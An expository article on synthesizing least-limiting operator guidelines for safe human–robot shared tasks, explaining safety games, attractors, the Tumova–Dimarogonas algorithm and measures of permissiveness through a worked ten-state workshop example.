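# Guidelines and Shields for Autonomous Systems That Depend on a Human Operator

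## The problem: a controller that cannot keep the system safe alone

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that shares its task with people, such as a robot arm that assembles products at a bench where a worker handles the same parts, or a car that steers itself along a road that pedestrians cross. The system's designer can decide how the autonomous part behaves, but not what the person does. To guarantee safety, control engineers usually look for a controller, the program behind the autonomous part, that prevents accidents whatever the person does. For some shared tasks no such controller exists, because the person can always cause an accident eventually.

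Researchers have developed two remedies for this problem. A guideline lists the actions that the person should avoid in each situation. A shield is a component that monitors commands while the system runs and replaces the dangerous ones. Researchers compute both from the same kind of model, a game on a graph in which the machine and the person take turns.

### The two motivating cases

Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), two control researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, proposed the guideline in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*. The conference version, Tumova and Dimarogonas (2016), has the same title. They start with a workshop where a person and a robot make a product ABC by attaching pieces of type A and type C to a piece of type B. The person can join A to a bare B or to a BC, and the robot can join C to a bare B or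 to an AB. An accident here means that both work on the same B piece at the same time. The designer can easily program the robot never to reach for a piece in the person's hand, but no robot program can keep the person from reaching for a piece in the robot's gripper.

In their other case, a pedestrian jumps out right in front of a self-driving car, and the collision is unavoidable however well the car drives. Other drivers can put an autonomous car in a similar position. In July 2026, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports Waymo's account that a car had struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the company's autonomous vehicle. That account does not establish whether the Waymo vehicle could have avoided the collision, but it shows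 how much a car's safety can depend on actions outside its designer's control.

### States, plays and strategies

Tumova and Dimarogonas describe the system by a finite number of situations so that they can reason about such cases exactly, for instance by dividing the workspace into cells and recording which cell each arm and each object is in. In the ABC workshop, a situation is a list of the pieces present and whether each is on the desk, in the person's hand or in the robot's gripper. A *state* is a situation plus whose turn it is.

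The *arena* is the graph of all these states. It has these ingredients:

- a finite set of states, each of which belongs either to the controller or to the *operator*, the person whose moves can be advised on but not chosen by the designer;
- an initial state, which belongs to the controller;
- a set of inputs (possible actions) for each player;
- a transition function, which gives for a state and an input available there the state that comes next.

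The controller and the operator take strict turns. Only small changes are needed to model a workshop where moves don't naturally alternate. A player who has nothing to do can use a "pass" input that changes only whose turn it is, and where one player would move twice running, the modeller can insert an extra state for the other player in between. Tumova and Dimarogonas call the controller the protagonist and the operator the adversary. They assume that the operator wants safety as much as anybody, and the operator is an adversary only in the mathematics, which allows for the worst possible choices.

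Their definition wrongly calls the transition function injective, which would mean that no two moves ever lead to the same state. Their own examples break this rule, and the definition works without it. Two different inputs in one state may lead to the same next state. This matters because a guideline forbids inputs, and how restrictive it is depends on how many it forbids.

*Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on this kind of game, describes what happens in an arena as the movement of a token from state to state. The player who owns the token's current state picks one of the available moves and pushes the token along it, then the owner of the next state does the same. This continues forever, so every state needs at least one move. The infinite sequence of states that the token visits is called a *play*.

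A *strategy* for a player is a rule that picks the player's next input based on everything that has happened so far. Formally, it is a function that maps each finite beginning of a play that ends in one of the player's own states to an input available in that state. A starting state and a strategy for each player determine exactly one play. A strategy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state, so the player chooses the same input every time the play visits that state. A memoryless strategy is far easier to store and check because it is just a table with one entry per state.

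The designer's aim is a *safety condition*, which requires that the play never enter an unsafe state. A controller strategy is winning from a given state if every play that starts there and follows the strategy avoids the unsafe states. The controller's strategy is fixed first, so it must work against every operator strategy. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy.

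### A workshop with ten states

A small invented workshop illustrates all of this. A robot arm and a worker assemble parts in rounds at one bench. In each round, the arm fetches a part and the worker lays out the bench. The worker can leave only a narrow gap for the arm, keep the bench open, or block the arm's path with a crate. Then the arm does its job while the worker keeps working at the bench. R marks the controller's states, H marks the operator's, and X marks the accident.

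| State | Who moves | Situation | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | controller | The arm fetches the next part | to H0 |
| H0 | operator | The worker lays out the bench | narrow to R1; open to R2; block to R3 |
| R1 | controller | The only free spot is a gap beside the worker | to H1 |
| H1 | operator | The gripper is down, close to the worker's hands | work to R0; reach, lean and push to X |
| R2 | controller | The whole bench is free | near to H2near; far to H2far |
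| H2near | operator | The arm works at the worker's end | work to R0; reach to X |
| H2far | operator | The arm works at the far end | work and rest, both to R0 |
| R3 | controller | A crate stands in the arm's path | to H3 |
| H3 | operator | The arm is swinging and cannot stop | every input to X |
| X | controller | Accident | irrelevant: the play is already lost |

The controller has a choice only in state R2, where the arm can go to the near or the far end of the bench. It therefore has two memoryless strategies, "always near" and "always far", but infinitely many strategies with memory, such as "far on the first ten visits, then near" or "near only if the worker left a narrow gap in the previous round".

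A play can avoid X forever. For example, if the worker always opens the bench, the arm always picks the far end, and the worker then works or rests, the token cycles from R0 through H0, R2 and H2far back to R0. The designer wants to know whether the controller can guarantee a play like this without relying on the worker.

### Solving an ordinary safety game

Trying out strategies one by one is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. The standard method goes backwards from the accident and collects every state from which the operator can force one. It begins with the unsafe states and keeps adding states by two rules, one for each player:

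A₀ = the unsafe states

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ, plus every operator state with *at least one* move into Aₖ, plus every controller state with *all* its moves into Aₖ

The difference between "at least one" and "all" carries the whole idea. In an operator state a single bad input is enough, because the operator may choose it. In a controller state one bad move does no harm as long as there is another, because the designer can have the controller take the other. The set can only grow, and the arena is finite, so after at most as many rounds as there are states nothing new comes in. The final set is known as the *attractor* of the unsafe states. In the workshop it grows like this:

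| Round | New states | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | The accident itself |
| 1 | H1, H2near, H3 | The operator has an input that leads straight to X |
| 2 | R1, R3 | The only move leads to H1 or to H3 |
| 3 | H0 | The operator can pick narrow, which leads to R1, or block, which leads to R3 |
| 4 | R0 | The only move leads to H0 |
| 5 | H2far | Work and rest both lead to R0 |
| 6 | R2 | Near leads to H2near and far to H2far, and both are now in the set |

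After round 6, the attractor contains all ten states. The winning region is the set of states outside the attractor, so here it is empty. The arm's program cannot by itself rule out an accident from any state, not even from R2 with the whole bench free.

R2 stays outside through the first five rounds because the far end still seems to offer an escape. But from the far end the play returns to R0, and from there the worker can lay out the bench again. At R2, the controller can therefore only delay the earliest possible accident. Choosing "near" exposes the arm to an accident within two moves, while choosing "far" postpones the earliest possible one to the sixth move (H2far, R0, H0, R1, H1, X).

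*Games on Graphs* (Giannetti, 2024), a short paper that shares its main title with the textbook, gives the usual proof that the procedure is correct. The proof assigns each state in the attractor a rank, the number of the round in which the procedure added it. From an operator state with a positive rank, the operator can always move to a state of lower rank. From a controller state with a positive rank, every move leads to a state of lower rank. Ranks are whole numbers and cannot fall forever, so the play reaches an unsafe state within as many moves as the rank of the starting state.

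From any state outside the attractor, the controller can keep the play from ever reaching an unsafe state by always choosing a move that stays outside. Every controller state there has such a move, because otherwise the second rule would have added the state to the attractor. The operator can't move the play into the attractor either, because the first rule would already have added any operator state with a move into it.

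From every state, either the controller can guarantee safety or the operator can force an accident, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where the outcome depends on who outguesses whom. Both players need only memoryless strategies, because the argument considers only the current state. In the workshop, this means that if neither "always near" nor "always far" is a winning rule for R2, no rule that takes earlier rounds into account is winning either.

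The computation is also fast. As Fijalkow explains, an efficient program follows the arrows of the graph backwards and handles each only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. For every controller state, the program counts the moves already known to lead into the set, and it adds the state when the count reaches the total number of its moves. The count for R2 rises to one when H2near is added and to two, its total, when H2far is added. The size of the graph can be the greater difficulty, because the number of situations multiplies with every object and position that the model has to record.

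An empty winning region means that the controller cannot guarantee safety, but it doesn't indicate how likely an accident is. The analysis assigns no probabilities to the worker's actions, so the region would still be empty for a careful worker who might use the bench for years without touching the arm.

### Giving up, scripting and advising

One response to this result is to accept that no controller can guarantee safety, so either the task is unsuitable for automation or the machine has to stay out of the person's way altogether. The second option is often available, but it may leave the machine doing no useful work. Suppose the arm had one more move at R0, "park", leading to an operator state from which every input leads back to R0. The attractor would then stop growing after round 3, because R0 would have a way out. The winning region would contain R0, R2, H2far and the new parked state,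 and the controller could keep everyone safe by parking in every round, but it would never assemble anything.

Read literally, the ABC workshop of Tumova and Dimarogonas has the same loophole. A robot that only picks up and puts down a type C piece never works on a B piece together with anyone. The example therefore lacks a safe controller only if the robot must also take hold of B pieces, which is the point of having it there. A safety condition alone does not require any output, and whether "do nothing" counts as a solution depends on which moves the modeller gives the machine. The ten-state workshop has no park move because the arm runs on a fixed cycle.

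The opposite response is to treat the person as part of the machine. The designer computes a joint plan for both players and gives the person a script. In the ABC workshop, as Tumova and Dimarogonas describe it, such a plan could tell the person to touch only bare B pieces, while the robot works only with the AB pieces that the person has made. In the ten-state workshop, the script might be "open, then work" in every round, with the arm always at the far end. Both plans are safe if people follow them exactly, but they also forbid harmless choices. The ten-state script, for example, rules out resting at H2far, although resting leads to the same state as working.

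The two extremes are still common a decade later. Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write in *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* that most game-based solutions constrain either the robot or the human too much. In their experiment, a robot arm and a person take turns placing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot must complete a pattern again and again, which is harder than avoiding an accident, and no strategy succeeds against every possible human behaviour.

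Tumova and Dimarogonas take an approach between these two. They assume that the operator cares about safety but has aims of their own and will not follow step-by-step instructions. One can reasonably ask such a person to avoid certain actions. In the ABC workshop, the advice would be not to reach for a piece that the robot is holding, which leaves the person free to work with a B or a BC. The pedestrian would be advised not to cross when a car is close. Advice never to cross the street would also keep them safe, but it would be needlessly restrictive.

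In the arena, advice of this kind is a guideline that lists, for each operator state, the inputs the operator is asked not to use, if any. This approach differs from two older lines of work that Tumova and Dimarogonas discuss. One computes assumptions about a system's surroundings as logical formulas, which are hard to give to a worker at a bench. The other, the supervisory control of discrete-event systems, restricts only the inputs that the designer already controls.

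In the ten-state workshop, the guideline should clearly forbid the worker from blocking the arm's path at H0, because after that the accident happens whatever the worker or the arm does. Whether it should also forbid the narrow layout is less obvious. A worker who chooses that layout and then keeps working at H1 stays safe, but must avoid three other inputs while the gripper is down.

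## Finding the operator actions that must be avoided

Some operator inputs make an accident certain, however well the controller and the operator behave afterwards. Blocking the arm's path with a crate is one such input in the ten-state workshop. Tumova and Dimarogonas find all such inputs with a short procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper. If any guideline can make safety possible, forbidding exactly these inputs does.

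### Good guidelines

Formally, a guideline is a function α that maps each operator state s to a set α(s) of inputs to avoid in that state. Every input in α(s) must be available in s, and the set may be empty. The advice depends only on the current state, so an operator who returns to the same state gets the same advice.

An operator who follows a guideline effectively plays on a smaller graph, the *restricted arena*, which lacks the operator's forbidden moves but keeps all the controller's moves. A guideline is *good* if the controller has a strategy on the restricted arena that keeps every play safe. The operator may still choose any permitted input, so the strategy must work against all of them.

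Safety therefore requires both an operator who follows the guideline and a controller with a suitable strategy. For example, a guideline that forbids only block at H0 and reach, lean and push at H1 is good because the strategy "always far" keeps every remaining play safe. With "always near", the same guideline fails because the worker may still reach into the arm's path at H2near.

A guideline may also forbid every input in some state, so that the play cannot continue. Tumova and Dimarogonas delete these dead ends and all moves into them, and repeat this until every remaining state has a move. If the start state is deleted, the guideline allows no play and cannot be good.

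This clean-up can make a guideline good under the definition even though nobody has warned the worker about the crate. Suppose a guideline forbids everything at H3, the reach inputs at H1 and H2near, and lean and push at H1, but contains no advice about block at H0. The clean-up then removes H3 because it is a dead end, R3 because its only move leads to H3, and the block move because it leads to R3. For practical use, the definition must also require that the operator has at least one permitted input left wherever the play can go while both sides keep to their parts.

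### Algorithm 1 step by step

The algorithm builds up the guideline and the *losing set* at the same time. The losing set contains the states from which the system cannot stay safe indefinitely, even if the controller and operator cooperate.

1. Begin with an empty guideline (lines 1–3).
2. In every unsafe state that belongs to the operator, forbid all inputs (lines 4–6). This is a formality, since the accident has already happened there.
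3. Let L₀ be the set of unsafe states, and set the round counter k to 0 (lines 7–8).
4. For every controller state in Lₖ, forbid all operator inputs that lead to it (lines 10–14).
5. Form Lₖ₊₁ from Lₖ by adding every state, of either player, whose moves *all* lead into Lₖ (line 15).
6. Increase k by one and go back to step 4, unless the last round added no state (lines 9 and 16–17).

In the workshop the only unsafe state is X, and it belongs to the controller, so step 2 has no effect. The rest takes three rounds:

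| Round | Set at the start | Inputs newly forbidden | State added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | reach, lean and push at H1; reach at H2near; every input at H3 | H3, because all its inputs lead to X |
| 2 | X, H3 | none | R3, because its only move leads to H3 |
| 3 | X, H3, R3 | block at H0 | none, so the algorithm stops |

H1 and H2near are not in the losing set because the worker can keep working in those states, which returns the play to R0. H0 is not in the set because only one of its three inputs leads to R3. Block is the last input on the list because it takes the longest to cause an accident, which happens two moves after the worker has put the crate down.

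The result is the *nominal guideline*, which forbids exactly the operator inputs that lead into the losing set. Under this guideline, the worker must never block the path, must only work while the gripper is down at H1, and must not reach across when the arm is at the near end. The guideline forbids nothing at H2far. Its entry for H3 has no practical use, because a worker who follows the advice at H0 never reaches H3.

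### Why the algorithm stops and why its answer is right

Every round except the last adds at least one state to the set. If there are any unsafe states, the set starts with at least one member, so at most |S| − 1 rounds can add a state, where |S| is the number of states. Nothing changes in the final round, so there are at most |S| rounds in total. The workshop has ten states and needs three rounds. The fast counting method for ordinary safety games also works here, with a counter for the operator's states as well as the controller's.

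Tumova and Dimarogonas prove the result correct in two lemmas. Lemma 1 covers the case where the start state lies in the losing set. Each state's rank is the round that added it, as in the proof for the attractor, but here every move from a state of positive rank leads to a state of lower rank, whoever makes it. A guideline can delete moves but can't add them. Every play therefore reaches an unsafe state within as many moves as the start state's rank, unless it reaches a dead end first, so no good guideline exists.

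Lemma 2 covers the opposite case, where the start state lies outside the losing set. As with the attractor, the controller always has a move that stays outside, and its strategy is to take one each time. Here the operator also always has an input that stays outside, since line 15 would otherwise have added the state to the set. The nominal guideline permits exactly these inputs, so the operator always has a permitted input and none of them leads into the losing set. The play therefore continues forever without reaching an unsafe state, and the nominal guideline is good, even with the extra condition about dead ends.

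Together, the lemmas show that some guideline can ensure safety exactly when the start state lies outside the losing set, and in that case the nominal guideline is enough. In the workshop, the start state R0 lies outside the losing set, so the job can be made safe.

A guideline can be good without containing all these prohibitions. In the first version of their paper, Tumova and Dimarogonas described the restrictions as both necessary and sufficient, but a later version claims only that they are sufficient. The later wording is safer. The guideline in the earlier example lets the worker reach across at H2near, yet it is still good because the controller can stay away from the near end. The paper contains a similar case, in which a good guideline gives no advice for a state where every input causes an accident, because the controller can avoid that state.

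A forbidden input can never be part of a safe play, because after it the play is in the losing set and will reach an unsafe state. The nominal guideline therefore leaves every safe play available to the operator.

### Where advice can help

The losing set can be much smaller than the attractor. In the workshop, it has three states instead of ten. The two sets differ only in their rule for operator states. An operator state is in the attractor if any of its inputs is bad, but it is in the losing set only if all of them are.

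Since "all" is the stricter test, the losing set always lies inside the attractor. This divides the arena into three regions, shown here for the workshop and for the variant in which the arm can also park at R0:

| Who can keep the play safe | Original workshop | With a park move |
|---|---|---|
| The controller alone (winning region) | no state | R0, R2, H2far and the parked state |
| Controller and operator together, but not the controller alone | R0, H0, R1, H1, R2, H2near, H2far | H0, R1, H1, H2near |
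| Nobody (losing set) | R3, H3, X | R3, H3, X |

In the middle region, safety depends on advice. If the play starts in the winning region, the controller needs no help, so an empty guideline is already good. Algorithm 1 does not account for this, and with the park move added it still produces the same five prohibitions at H0, H1 and H2near, even though the arm could keep everybody safe by parking forever. The prohibitions are still useful there because they let the arm leave its parking position and assemble something. But a designer who cares only about safety should compute the winning region first and ask the operator for help only if the start state lies outside it.

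Supervisory control of discrete-event systems, a branch of control theory with a similar aim, does not solve the workshop's problem because restricting the controller cannot enlarge the winning region. It describes a plant as a sequence of events, some controllable, such as starting a machine, and others uncontrollable, such as a breakdown. A supervisor watches the events and can disable only the controllable ones. If an uncontrollable event would lead to disaster, the supervisor has to disable the last controllable event before it.

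In the workshop, the only controllable choice is between near and far at R2. A supervisor could rule out near, but the worker could still block the path in the next round. A guideline instead removes only operator moves. Tumova and Dimarogonas don't penalize restrictions on the controller, because the controller only has to keep the system safe. Guidelines are weaker than a supervisor's prohibitions, which disable events outright. The operator can ignore a guideline, so the proof of safety holds only as long as the operator complies.

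### The same prohibitions as a safety assumption

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann had already described the same set of forbidden moves for another purpose in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008). Synthesis is the automatic construction of a system from a specification of what it should do. Several of the hardware specifications they wrote were impossible to satisfy, because the environment, meaning whatever supplies the system's inputs, could always force a violation. They asked what must be assumed about the environment for a correct system to exist. In their game, the system has the controller's role and the environment has the operator's.

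A *safety assumption* in their sense is a set of environment moves assumed never to occur. It is *safe-sufficient* for a state if the system has a strategy from that state under which every play either stays safe or contains one of these moves. This condition is close to the definition of a good guideline, but some poor assumptions also satisfy it.

They show this with a specification for one input signal, *in*, and one output signal, *out*. Whenever *in* is high, *out* must be high one step later, and whenever *out* is high, it must be low one step later. If the environment raises *in* twice in a row, *out* would have to be high and low at once. Two different assumptions, each of which removes a single move from the game graph, make a correct system possible:

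- The environment never raises *in* while the system holds *out* low. The only correct system then keeps *out* low for ever, and *in* never goes high either.
- The environment never raises *in* again in the step where the system is answering an earlier *in*. A correct system must then keep *out* low unless *in* was high one step before.

Both assumptions forbid equally few moves, so that count can't be used to choose between them, and Chatterjee and colleagues find neither satisfactory. Banning a high *in* while *out* is low is excessive, because a single high *in* does no harm. To exclude such cases, they also require an assumption to be *non-restrictive*, meaning that no safe play contains a forbidden move.

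Similarly, once the worker in the workshop has agreed not to block the path, one can avoid the dangers at H1 either by forbidding reach, lean and push there or by forbidding narrow at H0, so that the play never gets to H1. Each option removes one arrow from the graph, since the three inputs at H1 all lead to the same state. Forbidding narrow is restrictive in the 2008 sense, because a worker who leaves a narrow gap and then simply works stays safe.

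Their Theorem 7 identifies a single smallest assumption that is non-restrictive and safe-sufficient from every state where cooperation can still keep the play safe. It forbids all environment moves that start outside the losing set and end inside it. In the hardware example, the environment must not raise *in* while *out* is high, as long as the system has kept to the specification. In the workshop, the forbidden moves are the arrows from H0 to R3, from H1 to X and from H2near to X. These are the nominal guideline's prohibitions without the idle entry for H3.

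The two requirements determine exactly which moves the assumption forbids. It has to forbid every move that enters the losing set from outside, because otherwise a play starting in the state before that move could enter the losing set immediately. It can't forbid any other move from a state outside the losing set, because that move stays outside and a safe play could continue from there. Computing the set of forbidden moves takes polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size.

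This argument excludes moves that start inside the losing set. If those moves count too, the trick with the dead end at H3 also works here. Forbidding the move from H3 to X then has the same effect as forbidding the crate, so the smallest assumption is no longer unique.

Uniqueness also depends on requiring the assumption to work from every state. Chatterjee and colleagues state uniqueness for a single starting state as well (Theorem 5), but it can fail in that case. Suppose one careless input from the worker could also cause an accident at the far end of the bench. A controller that starts at R0 needs only one end to be safe, so it is enough to forbid the dangerous input at either the near end or the far end. These two assumptions are equally small and equally non-restrictive. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) accordingly describes the minimal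 safety assumptions as efficient to compute but "not unique".

For safety, the lists of inputs that Tumova and Dimarogonas use differ only slightly from the logical formulas they contrast them with, because Chatterjee and colleagues also start with a list of moves and then turn it into a formula. The larger novelty in Tumova and Dimarogonas's 2015 work is that they compare good guidelines by a long-run average of restrictions.

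### Assumptions that nobody can abuse

A controller could satisfy a guarantee of the form "safe if the operator complies" without keeping the system safe, by driving the operator into a situation where every input breaks the guideline. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player gets injured. If the match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

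The nominal guideline gives the controller no such opening outside the losing set, because the operator always has a permitted input there. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) makes this one of three requirements. An assumption should be *sufficient*, so that the system can win from every state where cooperation could succeed; *implementable*, so that the environment can keep to it whatever the system does; and *permissive*, so that it excludes no play that meets the specification. The paper considers systems of several components, where engineers derive the assumptions before settling the design of any component. An assumption that excludes a workable joint behaviour may then leave another component with no solution. Similarly, a worker with aims of their own may need a harmless option that a careless guideline forbids.

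For a safety condition, the moves in Theorem 7 meet all three requirements. Anand and colleagues object that the 2008 assumptions are in general not permissive and are NP-hard to compute, so no fast general method is known. Those objections apply to the fairness assumptions that Chatterjee and colleagues add for liveness conditions, not to the safety part.

Newer work on robots keeps such prohibitions separate from other advice. In Gitelson and colleagues' block-placing system, the advice computed for the person includes a set of unsafe actions to avoid. The robot warns the person whenever an unsafe action is available in the current state, but gives its other advice only after the person has withheld cooperation too often.

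There is also some evidence that people notice the difference between weak and strong assumptions. In *Follow my Advice*, Schuppe, Torre and colleagues (2023) computed the weakest assumptions about a person's behaviour that suffice for a robot's task and turned them into advice at run time. In their online user study, participants rated a robot that gave this advice as safer, more intelligent and more compliant than one that gave more frequent advice based on stronger assumptions. The advice also led to fewer violations of the task's specification than no communication.

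## Measuring how much a guideline restricts the operator

The nominal guideline lets the worker leave a narrow gap for the arm, but then the worker must avoid three actions while the gripper is down. A guideline that also forbids the narrow layout is equally safe, and the need to avoid those three actions never arises. To choose between good guidelines, Tumova and Dimarogonas assign each one a *level of limitation*, the worst-case long-run average number of forbidden inputs per operator turn under the controller's best strategy. A *least-limiting* guideline is a good guideline with the lowest possible level.

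### The formula

Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the operator states that a play visits, in order, and let |α(h)| be the number of inputs that the guideline α forbids in state h. For a controller strategy σ, the worst average is

γ(σ) = sup over τ of limsup (as n → ∞) of (1/n) · (|α(h₁)| + |α(h₂)| + … + |α(hₙ)|)

and the level of limitation is

λ(α) = inf over σ of γ(σ)

Here τ ranges over all operator strategies that follow the guideline, and σ ranges over the controller strategies that keep every play safe in which the operator follows the guideline. "Sup" and "inf" are the highest and lowest values, or the limits that the values approach if there is no highest or lowest.

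The innermost part is an average over the first n operator turns. It counts what the guideline forbids in the states the play visits, whether or not the operator wanted to do it. This average may not converge as n grows. Suppose the worker follows the nominal guideline and the arm always picks the far end. If the worker alternates between stretches of narrow rounds and stretches of open rounds, each ten times as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between about 0.6 and 1.9, and the limsup is the upper value.

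The definition uses a sup because nobody controls the operator, who may prefer the permitted actions that lead to the most heavily restricted states. It uses an inf because the designer can choose the controller's strategy and will choose the one that restricts the operator least.

A burden that occurs only once does not affect a long-run average. In one of Tumova and Dimarogonas's examples, the operator's first move sends the play into one of two loops. The nominal guideline allows both, and one has a forbidden input on every operator turn, so the level is 1. Adding a prohibition on the first turn keeps the play out of that loop and lowers the level to 0. The level would still be 0 if the first turn had a thousand forbidden inputs. The workshop has no one-off burdens, because every round returns to R0.

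### The level in the workshop

Each round contains two operator turns, one at H0 and the other at H1, H2near or H2far. The average is therefore half the number of forbidden inputs in a round.

| Guideline | Arm's choice at R2 | Worst permitted habit of the worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | near or far | narrow in every round | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 |
| Nominal, with narrow also forbidden | far | open in every round | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 |
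| Nominal, with narrow also forbidden | near | open in every round | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 |

The nominal guideline has a level of 2. A worker who always leaves a narrow gap never lets the play reach R2, so the arm's choice makes no difference. If the narrow layout is forbidden, the worker must open the bench, so the arm can go to the far end and the level is 1. The nominal guideline is therefore not least-limiting, although it contains only prohibitions that protect against a certain accident.

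Forbidding the narrow layout adds one forbidden input to every round and saves three. Tumova and Dimarogonas point out that additional restrictions can lower the level in this way, by keeping the play away from states with many forbidden inputs. Whether an early prohibition pays off depends on the numbers, as an example by Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, illustrates. A player in their game must reach a goal and pays a penalty for every move of their own that they rule out on the way:

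- At state d, the player can rule out the move to b for a penalty of 2. Leaving it open risks a penalty of 6 at b, so the early cut is cheaper.
- At state a, the player can rule out the moves to b and c and go through d, for a total of 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. Ruling out only the move to c costs at most 1 + 6 = 7, so here it is better to leave b open.

The improvement from 2 to 1 in the workshop also depends on assuming the worst case. Suppose a worker under the nominal guideline chooses the narrow layout in a share p of the rounds, and the arm always uses the far end. Narrow rounds average 2 forbidden inputs per turn and open rounds 0.5, so the overall average is 0.5 + 1.5p. This is below 1 when p is less than a third, so a worker who seldom wants the narrow layout meets fewer prohibitions under the nominal guideline than under the one with the lower level. For a worker who always opens the bench,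 the additional prohibition doubles the average from 0.5 to 1.

The level also depends on the modeller's choices. Reach, lean and push at H1 all lead straight to the accident, so another modeller might describe them as a single input, "interfere". The nominal guideline would then have a level of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and forbidding the narrow layout would bring no improvement. The level does not depend on how many inputs remain, so three forbidden inputs count the same whether the operator has one other option or a hundred.

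### Other measures of restriction

A simpler measure is the number of inputs a guideline forbids. Chatterjee and colleagues compare their safety assumptions in a similar way, by counting forbidden moves. In the workshop, forbidding two inputs, block and narrow at H0, is enough provided the arm always goes to the far end. The non-restrictive set, which is the nominal guideline without its idle entry for H3, forbids five.

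The length of the list of prohibitions doesn't reflect how often the operator meets each one. Tumova and Dimarogonas compare three good guidelines for one small arena, with one, two and five forbidden inputs. The shortest and the longest both have a level of 1, because the longest one's four additional prohibitions apply in states that the controller has to avoid anyway. The guideline with two forbidden inputs has a level of 2, because both prohibitions apply in a state that the play always returns to.

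We can also measure how much a guideline restricts the operator by looking at what it still allows. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proposes comparing strategies by the sets of plays they allow. A strategy may leave several moves open, and it is at least as permissive as another if it allows every play that the other allows. The paper proves that a most permissive winning strategy exists for safety games. This strategy needs no memory and permits every move that stays inside the winning region. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) builds on this result and adds that the forbidden moves can be found in time proportional to the number of moves in the graph.

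Their strategies restrict the controller, but one can compare guidelines in the same way, by the safe plays they leave open to both players together. The nominal guideline is then the best possible, because it leaves all safe plays open. Forbidding the narrow layout removes every safe play with a narrow round, so it makes the guideline strictly worse by this measure.

| Guideline | Forbidden inputs, without the idle entry for H3 | Level of limitation | Safe plays left open |
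|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 | 2 | all |
| Nominal, with narrow also forbidden | 6 | 1 | those without a narrow round |
| Only block and narrow forbidden | 2 | 1 | those without a narrow round |

Bernet and colleagues give two reasons for keeping as many behaviours as possible: a permissive strategy copes better when some action is temporarily unavailable, and it leaves more room to refine the design later. Both reasons apply to the workshop. If a heavy fixture jams and the worker can't clear the bench for an hour, the nominal guideline still permits the narrow layout, while the stricter guideline leaves the worker only the option of waiting, which the model has no input for. Nayak (2026), in a doctoral thesis on controllers for physical systems, likewise criticises existing approaches for assumptions that are often too restrictive and limit the behaviours a system can safely accommodate.

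However, comparing sets of plays often doesn't show which guideline is more restrictive. If one guideline forbids the narrow layout and another forbids the open one, neither set contains the other, although the levels of limitation differ (1 and 2.5, if both guidelines also contain the nominal prohibitions). For objectives other than safety, a most permissive winning strategy may not even exist. For this reason, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, use a numerical measure, the long-run average weight of the moves that a strategy blocks. The level of limitation is the same idea with all weights equal to 1, applied to the operator's moves instead of the controller's.

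The earlier paper by Bouyer and colleagues considers the plain sum and a discounted sum of the penalties, as well as their average. The plain sum suits tasks that end, such as reaching a goal. In the workshop it is infinite for all three guidelines in the table, because the worker meets at least one prohibition in every round. With a discounted sum, each turn counts for a fixed fraction d of the turn before. Measured from the start of the round, the total penalty is 1 + 3d for a narrow round under the nominal guideline and 2 for an open round under the stricter guideline. Forbidding the narrow layout is worthwhile only if d is greater than one third, so a designer who cares mostly about the next few moves would keep the nominal guideline.

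None of these measures accounts for how well the work itself goes. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, by Brihaye and Goeminne, treats performance and restriction as a trade-off. In one of its games, a player must reach a target at low cost while blocking as few moves as possible. The player can guarantee a cost of 6 at best, which requires a penalty of 12 for blocked moves. Leaving one more move open cuts the penalty to 2 but raises the guaranteed cost to 16. The designer can either decide beforehand whether cost or penalty has priority, or compute all the best combinations and pick one. A workshop manager may face a similar choice if the layout that requires the least advice is also the slowest.

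### Losing an option the operator values

The name "least-limiting" can be misleading. A worker may like the narrow layout best, perhaps because it leaves room for a half-finished part. Once a guideline forbids both that layout and blocking, the worker can only open the bench at H0, so the advice amounts to an instruction, which guidelines were supposed to avoid. The nominal guideline leaves the worker a choice at H0, and they may gladly accept three prohibitions at H1 in return, especially if they had never thought of leaning or pushing near a lowered gripper.

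Tumova and Dimarogonas partly address this by distinguishing the prohibitions of the nominal guideline, which they call *hard advice*, from any others, which they call *soft advice*. The operator must follow hard advice for safety, but can ignore soft advice and face more restrictions later. The prohibition on the narrow layout is soft, so a worker who wants the gap may still choose it, but must then follow the hard advice at H1. The guideline therefore discourages this option without removing it, provided that the interface makes the difference between hard and soft advice clear to the worker.

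Another answer is to weight the inputs. If the narrow layout has weight w and every other input has weight 1, forbidding the narrow layout gives a level of (1 + w)/2, compared with 2 for the nominal guideline. The nominal guideline is therefore less limiting when w exceeds 3. But someone has to choose w, and the game contains no information about what the worker values. Goeminne and Monmege come closer to representing such preferences in *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games*. They apply the 2009 penalties to games where each player has their own goal, and look for sets of permitted actions from which no player gains by deviating alone.

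There is little evidence on which measure best matches what people experience as a restriction. In the user study by Schuppe and colleagues, the robot that participants preferred gave less frequent advice and based it on weaker assumptions, so either difference could explain the ratings.

### Two faults in the printed definitions

Applying the definitions of Tumova and Dimarogonas to the workshop reveals two faults that their paper does not discuss. One is that the level can miss a restriction on the operator. They delete dead ends and all moves into them before computing the level, but the formula counts only the inputs that the guideline lists. If the deletion removes an operator's move, the operator loses an option and the level does not rise.

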